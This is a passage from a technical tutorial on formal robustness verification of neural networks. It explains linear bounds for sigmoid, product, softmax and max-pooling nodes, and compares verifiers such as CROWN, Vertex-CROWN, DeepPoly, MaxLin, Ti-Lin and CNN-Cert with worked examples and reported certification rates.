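For l = −2 the solution is about d = 0.92. Any point of contact between 0.92 and 2 gives a sound upper line. At d = 0.92 the line is exact at z = −2, passes through 0.53 at z = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, and reaches 0.94 at z = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.88. At d = 2 the line is exact at z = 2 but passes through 0.67 at z = 0 and 0.46 at z = −2. Which line is better depends on which inputs matter for the final bound. The lower line follows the same rules with left and right exchanged. Li and colleagues treat the sine function between −π and π the same way, since it is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones.

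Before optimisation became common, researchers looked for a good fixed rule for choosing the lines, such as minimising the area between them and the curve, as CROWN does for the lower line of a ReLU. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) compared the verifier VeriNet, which follows this rule, with DeepCert, which doesn't. On a four-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, with changes of up to ε to every pixel, the certified radii were almost equal, at 0.03594 for VeriNet and 0.03587 for DeepCert. On a six-layer network, VeriNet's radius was 16% smaller than DeepCert's (0.03024 compared with 0.03602).

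Xiao and colleagues prove that the least-area lines are the best for propagation through one layer, but the result doesn't extend to later layers. Another rule, Newise, is provably the best for whole networks, but only for monotonic ones, such as networks without negative weights. Xiao and colleagues' own rule, Ti-Lin, places the tangent at the neuron's value for the unperturbed input wherever that tangent is sound. It gave larger radii than both VeriNet and DeepCert in 96.67% of their cases. Ti-Lin is still a fixed rule, so every backward pass uses the same lines. Some alpha-CROWN implementations also use fixed lines for some functions, such as Luna for sigmoid.

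### Products of two variables

Products of two varying quantities occur in transformers, in gated networks such as LSTMs and in the equations of many physical systems. Suppose p lies in [lₚ, uₚ] and q lies in [l_q, u_q]. Then p − lₚ and q − l_q are never negative, and neither is their product:

(p − lₚ)(q − l_q) = pq − l_q·p − lₚ·q + lₚ·l_q ≥ 0.

Moving everything except pq to the other side gives a linear lower bound. The distances to the upper limits, uₚ − p and u_q − q, give a second one. Multiplying a distance to a lower limit by a distance to an upper limit gives two upper bounds. These are the four McCormick planes:

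pq ≥ l_q·p + lₚ·q − lₚ·l_q,

pq ≥ u_q·p + uₚ·q − uₚ·u_q,

pq ≤ u_q·p + lₚ·q − lₚ·u_q,

pq ≤ l_q·p + uₚ·q − uₚ·l_q.

Li and colleagues call them optimal. They also note that any weighted average of the two lower planes is a valid lower bound, and any weighted average of the two upper planes is a valid upper bound. The weight is another parameter a verifier can tune.

The derivation also shows that the first plane lies below pq by exactly (p − lₚ)(q − l_q). This error is zero along the edges p = lₚ and q = l_q, and it equals the full area of the rectangle at the opposite corner. The second lower plane has the same error with the corners exchanged. Averaged over the rectangle, the error of each plane is a quarter of the area, and so is the error of any weighted average of the two. Minimising the volume between plane and product therefore doesn't determine which to use, and the best choice depends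 on the rest of the network.

The planes allow p and q to vary independently. If both are the same variable x in [−1, 1], the product is x², and the two lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, which both equal −1 at x = 0. If x² is treated as one function, its tangent at 0 is a valid lower bound and gives x² ≥ 0. alpha-beta-CROWN has a separate square operator, so a user can avoid the looser bound by writing the operation as a square.

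### Softmax in steps or as a whole

Transformers combine products with a harder operation, softmax. Their input is a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token in the sequence as the product of two vectors. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the layer as two matrix multiplications and a softmax, and says the verification of transformers is still at a very early stage.

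Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first algorithm for the task. They name two new difficulties, non-linear operations that combine several varying quantities and dependence between positions in the sequence. For scores x₁ to x_K, the first softmax weight is

w₁ = e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + … + e^x_K).

Shi and colleagues break this into steps, with exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each step linearly. A 2021 method by Bonaert and colleagues avoids the product by dividing through by e^x₁:

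w₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^dⱼ), where dⱼ = xⱼ − x₁ and the sum runs over the other scores.

The exponential and the reciprocal are both convex for positive arguments, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds each from below. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting formulas and shows that linearising every step loses precision.

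They plot the case of two scores with d between −2 and 2. Softmax is then the sigmoid of −d, which is 0.5 at d = 0. The sum 1 + e^d ranges from 1.14 to 8.39, but the tangent to the exponential drops to 0 at the left end, so the verifier must allow the sum to be as low as 1. The chord of the reciprocal from 1 to 8.39 then passes far above the curve. At d = 0, where the sum is 2, the chord gives 0.88, and the error from the tangent raises this to 0.91. A constant upper bound would be lower, at 0.88.

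Wei and colleagues keep the bounds curved for as long as possible. They combine convex and concave bounds for the steps into one curved bound on the whole softmax, and only then take a tangent plane, which is also a sound bound. They do this for two decompositions. One uses the exponential and the reciprocal. The other uses the logarithm of the softmax, −log(1 + Σ e^dⱼ), which is a concave function of the scores, and then takes the exponential of the result. The formulas give these bounds at d = 0, where each tangent plane touches its curved bound:

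| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear bounds on every step | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, one tangent plane | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Logarithm, one tangent plane | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Sigmoid as a single function | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The last row uses the sigmoid lines that touch the curve at ±0.92. This option is available only for two scores, but it shows how much the decomposition itself can loosen the bounds.

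The choice of softmax bound affects how many images a verifier can certify. Wei and colleagues trained three attention networks on MNIST to resist attacks and ran the same CROWN-style verifier with different softmax bounds. On the medium network, with changes of up to 5/256 per pixel, linear bounds on every step certified 30.0% of 500 test images. A single tangent plane certified 62.4% when the bound used the exponential and reciprocal, and up to 71.6% when it used the logarithm. On the largest network at 6/256, the best tangent-plane bound certified only 11.6%, compared with 1.6% for linear bounds on every step.

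However, the new bounds made little difference on a transformer that classifies film reviews. They raised the certified share from 45.0% to at most 47.2% at a perturbation of 0.1, and all methods gave the same result for the two smallest perturbations. The softmax was probably not the main source of looseness there. None of the new bounds was always best. The strongest one certified 2,572 of the 4,500 MNIST cases, and all four methods together certified 2,628.

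### Solving the softmax problem exactly

The backward pass never needs a bound on each softmax weight separately. It needs a bound on a weighted sum of them, and knows the coefficients when it reaches the softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, use this to compute an exact minimum. Given coefficients c₁ to c_K and a range for each score, they minimise

(Σ cⱼyⱼ) / (Σ yⱼ), where yⱼ = e^sⱼ.

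If every score except sᵢ is fixed, the expression has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D). Its derivative with respect to yᵢ is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on yᵢ. Each score can therefore move to one end of its range without raising the value, so the minimum occurs at some corner of the box of scores.

A box has 2ᴷ corners, but the verifier only needs to check K + 1 of them. The expression is a weighted average of the coefficients. At its minimum, scores whose coefficients are below the average are as high as possible, and scores whose coefficients are above it are as low as possible. The verifier therefore sorts the coefficients and tries each point where the scores could switch from high to low. Sorting takes most of the time, which is of order K log K.

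Suppose three scores lie between −1 and 1 and their weights have coefficients 0, 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 1.33 when all three scores are −1, 0.43 when only the first is raised to 1, 0.66 when the first two are raised, and 1.33 when all three are raised. The exact minimum is 0.43. Bounding the weights separately gives a lower bound of only (1 + 3) × 0.063 = 0.25, because the second and third weights can each be as small as 0.063. They can't both be that small at once, because each reaches its minimum only when the other's score is high.

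No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can give a higher bound. But replacing each score with a range discards information about how the scores depend on the input. CROWN's linear relaxation keeps part of that information, so it isn't obvious in advance which approach is better.

In the experiments, using the exact minimum usually certified more images than CROWN. On small attention networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1, with 16 tokens and ε = 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new verifier, Vertex-CROWN, certified 77.8%. With all ten digits at ε = 0.02, the figures were 3.3% and 12.9%. For networks with further non-linear layers after the attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both bounds and keep the higher one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this raised the certified share of all test images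 from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02, but only from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01.

Vertex-CROWN did better than alpha-CROWN in several settings with larger perturbations, but worse on a residual block at ε = 0.03, where alpha-CROWN had more slopes to optimise. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for alpha-CROWN. All the tested networks have a single attention block and no layer normalisation, so they are far simpler than the transformers used in practice.

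### Width, number of inputs and lost dependence

The width of the intermediate bounds affects every relaxation, but some more than others. For a ReLU with a range from −r to r, the gap between the upper line and the function is largest at 0, where it is r/2, so halving the range halves the gap. For a smooth curve, halving a short range cuts the gap between chord and curve to about a quarter, and for a product, halving both ranges cuts the error to exactly a quarter. For the exponential, the gap grows even faster as the range widens. At 0, where the exponential is 1, its chord is at 1.13 for the range from −0.5 to 0.5, 1.54 for −1 to 1 and 3.76 for −2 to 2. GenBaB, a 2025 branch-and-bound method for general non-linear functions, takes advantage of this by splitting wide ranges.

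Wide ranges explain why CROWN's bounds fell so sharply in the experiment with the digits 0 and 1. With 16 tokens, its average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 at ε = 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05, compared with 4.6, 2.4 and −2.1 for Vertex-CROWN. A linear relaxation can fall below the smallest coefficient, but an exact minimum over the score ranges cannot, because it is still a weighted average of the coefficients.

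More inputs also make the bounds looser. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi varied the number of scores K in synthetic attention problems and measured the average gap between the certified bound and the lowest margin that an attack could find:

| Scores K | Wei and colleagues' logarithmic bounds | Exact minimum over the score ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.456 |
| 16 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| 64 | 0.671 | 0.541 |
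| 128 | 0.677 | 0.543 |

The difference between the columns is the looseness of the softmax relaxation, which rises from 0.07 to 0.13 as K grows. Most of the gap remains with the exact minimum. Some of it may come from attacks that missed the worst input, but much of it probably comes from lost dependence. Score intervals allow combinations of scores that no input produces. Vertex-CROWN also bounds the values separately from the scores, although both depend on the same input, and it minimises each row of the attention matrix separately.

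A good choice of input variables can preserve such a dependence. In Le and colleagues' radio decoder, an unknown phase error rotates all received symbols by the same angle. Giving each coordinate its own interval lets every symbol rotate differently. Le and colleagues instead added a linear layer in front of the decoder, with the two coordinates of the shared rotation as its inputs. On their large network, this lowered the median certified bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27.

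## Why a max node is hard to relax

A max node outputs the largest of its inputs. Ostrovsky and colleagues noted that by 2022 max nodes had received far less attention than ReLU and had no agreed standard relaxation. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that most incomplete verifiers focus on ReLU and sigmoid, which are functions of one variable and simpler to enclose.

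### A selection that depends on the input

Let m = max(x₁, …, xₖ), where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. If the same xᵢ were largest throughout the input region, m would equal that xᵢ, and the verifier could treat the node as linear. But a small change to an image can change which xᵢ is largest.

If the lower limit of one input xᵢ is at least as large as every other input's upper limit, then xᵢ is always the maximum. The relaxation m = xᵢ is then exact as both a lower and an upper bound. For example, if the inputs have ranges [2, 3], [0, 1.5] and [−1, 2], then m = x₁.

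Even when no input dominates, the bounds can rule some inputs out. If the ranges are [0, 1], [0.5, 2] and [−1, 0.4], the third input can never be the maximum because it is at most 0.4 and the second is at least 0.5. The verifier can drop the third input, but the ranges of the other two still overlap.

When several candidates remain, the node is unstable. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) studies the general case, the maximum of several linear functions over a common region. The region divides into one piece per function, where that function is at least as large as all the others. For a max node, the boundaries between pieces have the form xᵢ = xⱼ, so a pool of four inputs has up to six boundaries and a pool of nine has up to 36.

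Each boundary of a max node depends on two inputs, so separate limits on those inputs may not show which is larger. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the boundary x₁ = x₂ is the diagonal of a square. Halving the range of x₁ gives two rectangles, and the diagonal still crosses both. A ReLU's only boundary is the point 0, so splitting its input range there makes the node linear on each side.

Whole-number variables can describe the selection exactly. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives each input a selector δᵢ that is either 0 or 1. The selectors must add up to 1, and for every i

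m ≥ xᵢ and m ≤ xᵢ + (U − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ),

where U is the largest upper limit. If δᵢ = 1, the two constraints force m = xᵢ. If δᵢ = 0, the upper constraint has no effect, because its right-hand side is at least U.

Allowing fractional selectors turns this exact description into a linear program but makes it loose. Suppose k inputs have the range [0, 1] and all are 0. Setting every selector to 1/k then allows m to be as high as 1 − 1/k, which is 0.75 for a pool of four, although the true value is 0.

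### Lower bounds are weighted averages

The lower side of the relaxation is the easier one because max is convex. An average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them, so

w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ ≤ max(x₁, …, xₖ)

for any weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. This holds for all values of the inputs, so the lower bound doesn't depend on the intermediate bounds.

When choosing a linear lower bound for max, the verifier only needs to consider weighted averages of the inputs. Suppose a linear function L lies below max throughout the box. At each point x, max(x) is the largest value of w·x over all permitted weights w, so some weights give w·x ≥ L(x). The minimax theorem lets us swap the order of minimising over x and maximising over w, so there is one fixed set of weights whose average is at least as tight a lower bound as L throughout the box.

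These weights play the same role as the slope α of a ReLU's lower line, and choosing them amounts to guessing which input is largest. Putting all the weight on x₁ gives an exact bound wherever x₁ is largest, but the bound is too low by x₂ − x₁ wherever x₂ is largest. With k inputs in [0, 1], equal weights reduce the largest possible error from 1 to 1 − 1/k, but the bound is then exact only where all the inputs are equal.

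The average of a max node's inputs sometimes gives a tighter lower bound on the max than any single input does. For example, let x₁ = x + 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Either input alone can fall to −0.9, but their equal-weight average is always 0.1, which is also the minimum of max(x₁, x₂).

### The upper side has several faces

To check that a linear function is an upper bound on max over a box, it is enough to check the corners, where each input is at one of its limits. This is because the linear function minus max is concave, and a concave function on a box takes its minimum at a corner. But a box with k inputs has 2ᵏ corners.

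*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines the optimal relaxation of a node as the largest convex function below it and the smallest concave function above it. The latter, called the concave envelope, is the best possible concave upper bound. Max is convex, so the largest convex function below it is max itself. Its values at the corners of the input box determine its concave envelope.

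If all inputs lie in [0, 1], max is 0 at the corner where every input is 0, and 1 at all other corners. The concave envelope is

min(1, x₁ + … + xₖ).

When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound on their max has two faces, the sum of the inputs and the constant 1. The sum is exact when at most one input is above 0, and the constant is exact when at least one input equals 1.

Unequal ranges can produce more faces. Take any number λ that is at least the largest lower limit. Then

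m ≤ λ + ReLU(x₁ − λ) + … + ReLU(xₖ − λ),

because the winner exceeds λ by at most its own ReLU term, and the other terms are never negative. Replacing each ReLU by its upper line over [lᵢ, uᵢ] gives a linear upper bound:

m ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(uᵢ − λ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The lowest of these bounds at each point is the concave envelope, since some mixture of corner values always reaches it. The only values of λ needed are the largest lower limit and any upper limits above it, which gives at most k faces. For three inputs with the ranges [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 3], they are

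x₁ + x₂ + x₃, 1 + x₂/2 + 2x₃/3, and 2 + x₃/3.

The sum is lowest near the corner (0, 0, 0). The plane with constant term 1 is lowest at (1, 1, 1), where its value is 2.17. The plane with constant term 2 gives the exact value, 3, at (1, 2, 3). Several published bounds for max are planes of this form.

A backward pass can carry only one upper function per node, and on the unit square we can calculate what this costs. Any linear function L satisfies

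L(0, 0) + L(1, 1) = L(1, 0) + L(0, 1).

The right-hand side must be at least 2, because max is 1 at both of those corners. But the true values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to only 1, so the errors there add up to at least 1. The constant 1 has all of this error at (0, 0), and the plane x₁ + x₂ has all of it at (1, 1). An average of the two planes splits the error between these corners.

### Why ReLU is easier

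A ReLU has one input and one kink, and its input range has two endpoints instead of 2ᵏ corners. The line through the function's values at those endpoints is its concave envelope, so a backward pass loses no tightness by using that line as the upper bound.

ReLU loses this advantage if we treat it as a function of the values that enter its weighted sum. Anderson and colleagues consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs in [0, 1]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 0, but the usual upper line allows 0.25. The plane 0.5x₂ is also a sound upper bound and is exact at that point. As a function of x₁ and x₂, this ReLU has two upper faces, 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂. By a result in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), a ReLU of a weighted sum of ten inputs can have between 10 and 1,260 upper inequalities.

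A verifier can avoid these extra faces by treating the weighted sum as a single variable, but this loosens the bound. The same simplification does not work for a max node with several candidates, because its output depends on more than one combination of its inputs.

### Inputs that move together

The concave envelope is the tightest concave upper bound over a box, where each input has its own range, but the inputs of a max node rarely vary independently. Li and colleagues define a linear relaxation over such a box, so it must hold for every combination of values in the box, including combinations that no network input can produce.

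Let a = x and b = x − 0.5, with x between 0 and 1. Then a is always 0.5 larger than b, so max(a, b) = a. The node still counts as unstable because the ranges of a and b, [0, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], overlap. One face of the envelope gives the bound max(a, b) ≤ 0.5 + 0.5a. At x = 0 this bound is 0.5, but the true value is 0.

The other face is a + 0.5b + 0.25, which equals 1.5x. It is exact at x = 0 but gives 1.5 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. Using both faces still leaves some error, since both give 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. The envelope has to cover the corner a = 0, b = 0.5, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

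Now let the network compute y = a − max(a, b), which is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −1, and either face alone gives y ≥ −0.5. Averaging the two faces with equal weights cancels the terms in x and gives y ≥ −0.25, the same bound as a linear program that uses both faces. Optimising the weights can therefore recover the tightness lost by carrying only one plane in the backward pass, but the bound stays below 0 because the relaxation ignores the dependence between a and b.

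The difference a − b is 0.5 everywhere, so bounding it directly would show that a is always the maximum. This is one reason for rewriting max as ReLUs. Anderson and colleagues describe another test that uses the dependence between a and b. It solves a linear program for each function to check whether that function is strictly larger than all the others at some point. No such point exists for b here, so the verifier could drop b. The test requires linear functions of the same variables, which are available in the first layer of a network but not after a non-linear layer.

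### How the error grows

One input is less likely to dominate in a larger pool. Suppose the midpoints of the k input ranges are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each range extends 0.05 to either side. An input dominates if its midpoint is at least 0.1 above the next highest, which happens with probability 0.9ᵏ. Neighbouring values in a real image are often similar, so overlaps are probably more common than this model predicts.

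When no input dominates, the pool size k affects the two bounds differently. For independent inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], the true maximum averages k/(k + 1), while any weighted average of the inputs averages 1/2. As k grows, the lower bound therefore gets worse and the constant upper bound of 1 gets better. No other single-plane upper bound has a smaller average error.

| Inputs k | Corners | Chance that one input dominates | Average error of the lower bound | Average error of the upper bound 1 |
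|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 512 | 39% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The two average errors always add up to 0.5, so for such inputs a larger pool doesn't widen the average gap between the bounds. But the constant has no slope, so a verifier that uses it passes a coefficient of 0 back to every input of the max node, and no terms can cancel in earlier layers. The plane x₁ + … + xₖ keeps the dependence on the inputs, but it exceeds the max by k − 1 when every input equals 1.

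In many convolutional networks, including the three that Ostrovsky and colleagues tested, max pooling follows a ReLU layer. The verifier has then already relaxed the inputs of the max node. Consider again the small network from the CROWN section, with s between −2 and 2:

h₁ = ReLU(s + 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(s).

The maximum of h₁ and h₂ is always h₁. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by exactly 0.5, but even with its best slopes, alpha-CROWN can prove only that h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.75, which doesn't rule out h₂ > h₁. At s = 0 the true maximum is 0.5. The linear upper bound on h₁ is 1.25 there, and relaxing the max node raises it to 2.25, whichever face the verifier uses.

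Max pooling after ReLU computes max(0, z₁, …, zₖ), where the zᵢ are the ReLU arguments, so 0 is another candidate for the maximum. Choosing a linear lower bound therefore requires guessing both which zᵢ is largest and whether its ReLU is active.

A ReLU layer before a max node can also make one input always the maximum. For example, the ranges [−1, 1] and [−2, −0.5] overlap, but ReLU maps the first to [0, 1] and the second to 0, so the max always equals the first ReLU output.

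### Max and min outside pooling layers

Networks such as PointNet, which classify three-dimensional point clouds, take the maximum of each feature over all points, so a single max node can have hundreds of inputs or more. The MaxLin verifier of Xiao and colleagues covers such networks as well as image classifiers. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so max replaces ReLU as the activation function.

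The same theory covers a min node, because min(x₁, …, xₖ) = −max(−x₁, …, −xₖ). The negation swaps the upper and lower bounds, so weighted averages of the inputs are upper bounds for min, and the faces that are hard to choose between lie below it.

The property being verified can also contain a max or min. Requiring that F₁(x) > 0 or F₂(x) > 0 is the same as requiring that max(F₁(x), F₂(x)) > 0. In control, Li and colleagues use such conditions to express implications, for example that a system must satisfy a safety condition whenever its state is in a certain region. If both inequalities must hold, the condition is min(F₁(x), F₂(x)) > 0. The verifier can prove each inequality separately, so it doesn't need to relax the min.

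For an "or" condition, alpha-beta-CROWN bounds all the alternatives in parallel and accepts a box of inputs as soon as one lower bound is positive. This is the same as putting all the weight on one input of the max. With the alternatives x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x, this test fails on the whole range from −1 to 1, although their average, which is always 0.1, would prove the property. Splitting the range at 0 also works, because each half then has an alternative that is positive throughout.

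A max also appears in the conditions for control barrier functions. A control barrier function h certifies that a controller can keep a system in the safe set, where h(x) ≥ 0. At each safe state, some permitted control action must satisfy an inequality that is linear in the action. If the permitted actions form a polytope (a region with flat sides), checking its corners is enough, so the search over infinitely many actions becomes a max over finitely many. For instance, three actuators with separate limits give eight corners.

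To prove this condition, the verifier needs only a lower bound on the max, so the weighted averages are enough.

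## The linear bounds published for max

Most of the upper bounds that researchers have proposed for a max node belong to the family of planes that also contains the faces of the concave envelope. For any λ that is at least the largest lower limit,

m ≤ λ + Σ ReLU(uᵢ − λ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The upper bounds in DeepPoly, CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin and MaxLin differ only in how they choose λ. CNN-ABS uses three values of λ together, and 3DCertify searches a list of candidate planes. This connection is hard to see in the published formulas because they use different notation and distinguish different cases. Most methods use one of the inputs as the lower bound.

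The choice matters only when the node is unstable. When one input dominates, DeepPoly, CNN-ABS, Ti-Lin and MaxLin all set m equal to it.

### How λ shapes the plane

Every plane in the family is sound, because the largest input exceeds λ by at most its own term in the sum, and the other terms are never negative.

At the bottom corner of the box, where all inputs are at their lower limits, the height of the plane is λ. When one input xᵢ is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits, the height is the larger of λ and uᵢ, which is exact if uᵢ ≥ λ. Lowering λ therefore tightens the plane near the bottom corner, but also makes it steeper, so it rises too high where several inputs are large at once.

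Take three inputs with lower limits 0, 0, 0 and upper limits 3, 2, 1. The formula becomes

m ≤ λ + ReLU(3 − λ)·x₁/3 + ReLU(2 − λ)·x₂/2 + ReLU(1 − λ)·x₃,

and the four natural choices of λ give these planes:

- λ = 3: m ≤ 3
- λ = 2: m ≤ 2 + x₁/3
- λ = 1: m ≤ 1 + 2x₁/3 + x₂/2
- λ = 0: m ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃

### DeepPoly, MaxLin and Ti-Lin

For an unstable node, DeepPoly sets λ to the largest of all the node's lower and upper limits, MaxLin to the second largest and Ti-Lin to the third largest. In the example, these values are 3, 2 and 1.

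DeepPoly's upper bound, as Ostrovsky and colleagues restate it, is simply the largest upper limit, a constant with no slope.

MaxLin keeps one slope. Let xᵢ be the input with the largest upper limit and uⱼ the second-largest upper limit. The bound that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024 is

m ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Only xᵢ can exceed uⱼ, so only xᵢ needs a slope. The plane rises from uⱼ to a maximum of uᵢ, so it is never above DeepPoly's constant. This fits the stated aim of keeping the maximum of the upper bound as small as possible.

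A small network in the same paper shows what the slope contributes. The network has inputs p between −1 and 1 and q between 0 and 2. A ReLU receives z = 2p − 2q, which lies between −6 and 2, so its output r lies between 0 and 2. A max node m then takes r and another input that is at most 1. MaxLin gives m ≤ 1 + r/2, and the ReLU's upper line is r ≤ 0.25z + 1.5. The network's output is m minus a second max node, which is at least p + q. Substituting everything gives

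output ≤ 1 + 0.5(0.25(2p − 2q) + 1.5) − p − q = 1.75 − 0.75p − 1.25q,

which is at most 2.5. With DeepPoly's constant of 2 for m, the same pass gives 2 − p − q, which can reach 3. The slope helps because part of the p in r cancels against the p in the second node.

Ti-Lin, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps two slopes. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the inputs with the two largest upper limits, and let λ be the third-largest upper limit or the largest lower limit, whichever is larger. The bound is

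m ≤ λ + (uᵢ − λ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) + (uⱼ − λ)(xⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The 2022 paper writes this as three cases, depending on the order of the limits. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes it as four cases, based on the three largest upper limits. Both versions describe the same plane. In each, one case is the stable node, and the others only determine whether λ is an upper or a lower limit. For instance, if x₁ lies in [0, 3] and x₂ in [1, 1.5], the third-largest limit is the lower limit of x₂, so λ = 1 and the bound is m ≤ 2x₁/3 + x₂.

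Ti-Lin's design relies on the corner of the box where xᵢ is at its upper limit and all other inputs are at their lower limits, and on the opposite corner. In the running example, these corners are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1), where the true maximum is 3 and 2 respectively. Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's planes are both exact at these corners. The centre of the box is halfway between them, so both planes have a height of 2.5 there, the average of 3 and 2.

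### CNN-Cert's pair of planes

*CNN-Cert* (2018) extended bound propagation from fully connected networks to convolutional networks with max pooling, batch normalisation and residual blocks. It bounds each block's output between two linear functions of the block's input and substitutes them backwards, as CROWN does with layers.

For max pooling it uses a plane through k chosen points, where k is the number of inputs. A plane over k inputs has k + 1 coefficients, so k points leave one number free. In the formula that Ostrovsky and colleagues give for this bound, the points are the corners where one input is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits, and the free number is λ. To simplify the formula, assume that the verifier has already dropped every input that can never be the largest. CNN-Cert then tries to make the slopes add up to 1:

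Σ (uᵢ − λ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) = 1, which gives λ = (Σ uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) − 1) / Σ 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

If this value is below the largest lower limit or above the smallest upper limit, CNN-Cert moves it to the nearer limit. The upper bound is the family's formula with this λ, so it is also sound.

The lower bound reuses the slopes. Write cᵢ for the slope of xᵢ and G for the sum of the slopes. Then

m ≥ η + Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − η),

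where η is the smallest lower limit if G < 1 and the largest upper limit if G > 1. If G = 1, η cancels out and can have any value. To check that this is sound, replace every xᵢ on the right by m. This can only raise the right-hand side, which becomes η + G(m − η). If G = 1, that is exactly m. If G < 1, then η is at most m, and scaling the non-negative difference m − η by G gives a result no larger than m. If G > 1, the difference is zero or negative, and scaling it up again gives a result no larger than m.

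When the slopes do add up to 1, the two planes are parallel, like Fast-Lin's two lines for a ReLU. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their 2025 paper with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−0.6, 1.4]. For these ranges CNN-Cert's λ is 0.2, and

0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ m ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.96.

Ti-Lin's upper bound here is 0.8x₁ + x₂ + 0.8, and MaxLin's is 0.2x₂ + 1.12. CNN-Cert's plane is the average of the two.

With the upper limits 3, 2 and 1, the slopes cannot add up to 1. The equation gives λ = 2/(1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.09, which is above the smallest upper limit, so CNN-Cert uses λ = 1. Its upper bound is then the same as Ti-Lin's. The slopes 2/3 and 1/2 add up to 7/6, so η = 3 and the lower bound is

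m ≥ 2x₁/3 + x₂/2 − 1/2.

This bound is looser than necessary, because the weighted average 2x₁/3 + x₂/3 is also a sound lower bound and is at least 1/6 higher at every point of the box.

CNN-Cert's upper bound agrees with Ti-Lin's here only because there are three inputs. A common pooling size is 2 × 2, which gives four. With lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 4, 3, 2 and 1, CNN-Cert again sets λ = 1, while Ti-Lin sets λ = 2:

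CNN-Cert: m ≤ 1 + 3x₁/4 + 2x₂/3 + x₃/2,

Ti-Lin: m ≤ 2 + x₁/2 + x₂/3.

At the centre of the box, CNN-Cert's bound is 4 and Ti-Lin's is 3.5. At the top corner, where the true maximum is 4, the bounds are 7 and 5.

### Several planes at once

A backward pass can use only one upper plane per node, but a linear program can use as many as we give it. Ostrovsky and colleagues designed the bounds in their verifier, CNN-ABS, for linear programs. On the lower side CNN-ABS includes m ≥ xⱼ for every input, which together describe the lower side of max exactly. On the upper side it uses three planes:

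- the one with λ equal to the largest lower limit
- the one with λ equal to the smallest upper limit that is not below the largest lower limit
- the one with λ equal to the second-largest upper limit, which MaxLin adopted later

For the running example, these are x₁ + x₂ + x₃, 1 + 2x₁/3 + x₂/2 and 2 + x₁/3.

These planes replace a mixture of older ones. Planet, a verifier from 2017, bounds m from above by the largest lower limit plus Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ), so every input has a slope of 1. This is sound because the largest input exceeds its own lower limit by xᵢ − lᵢ, and that lower limit is at most the largest one. When all lower limits are equal, Planet's plane is the family's plane with the smallest permitted λ. Otherwise it is looser. For x₁ in [0, 3] and x₂ in [1, 1.5], Planet's bound is x₁ + x₂, while λ = 1 gives 2x₁/3 + x₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, where the true maximum is 3, Planet's bound is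 4 and the bound with λ = 1 is 3.

CNN-Cert's upper plane is redundant given the first two planes of CNN-ABS. At any fixed point of the box, the plane's height is linear in λ, which ranges from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit above it. The height is therefore lowest at one end of this range, and CNN-ABS includes the planes at both ends. DeepPoly's constant is also redundant, because the plane with the second-largest upper limit is never above it.

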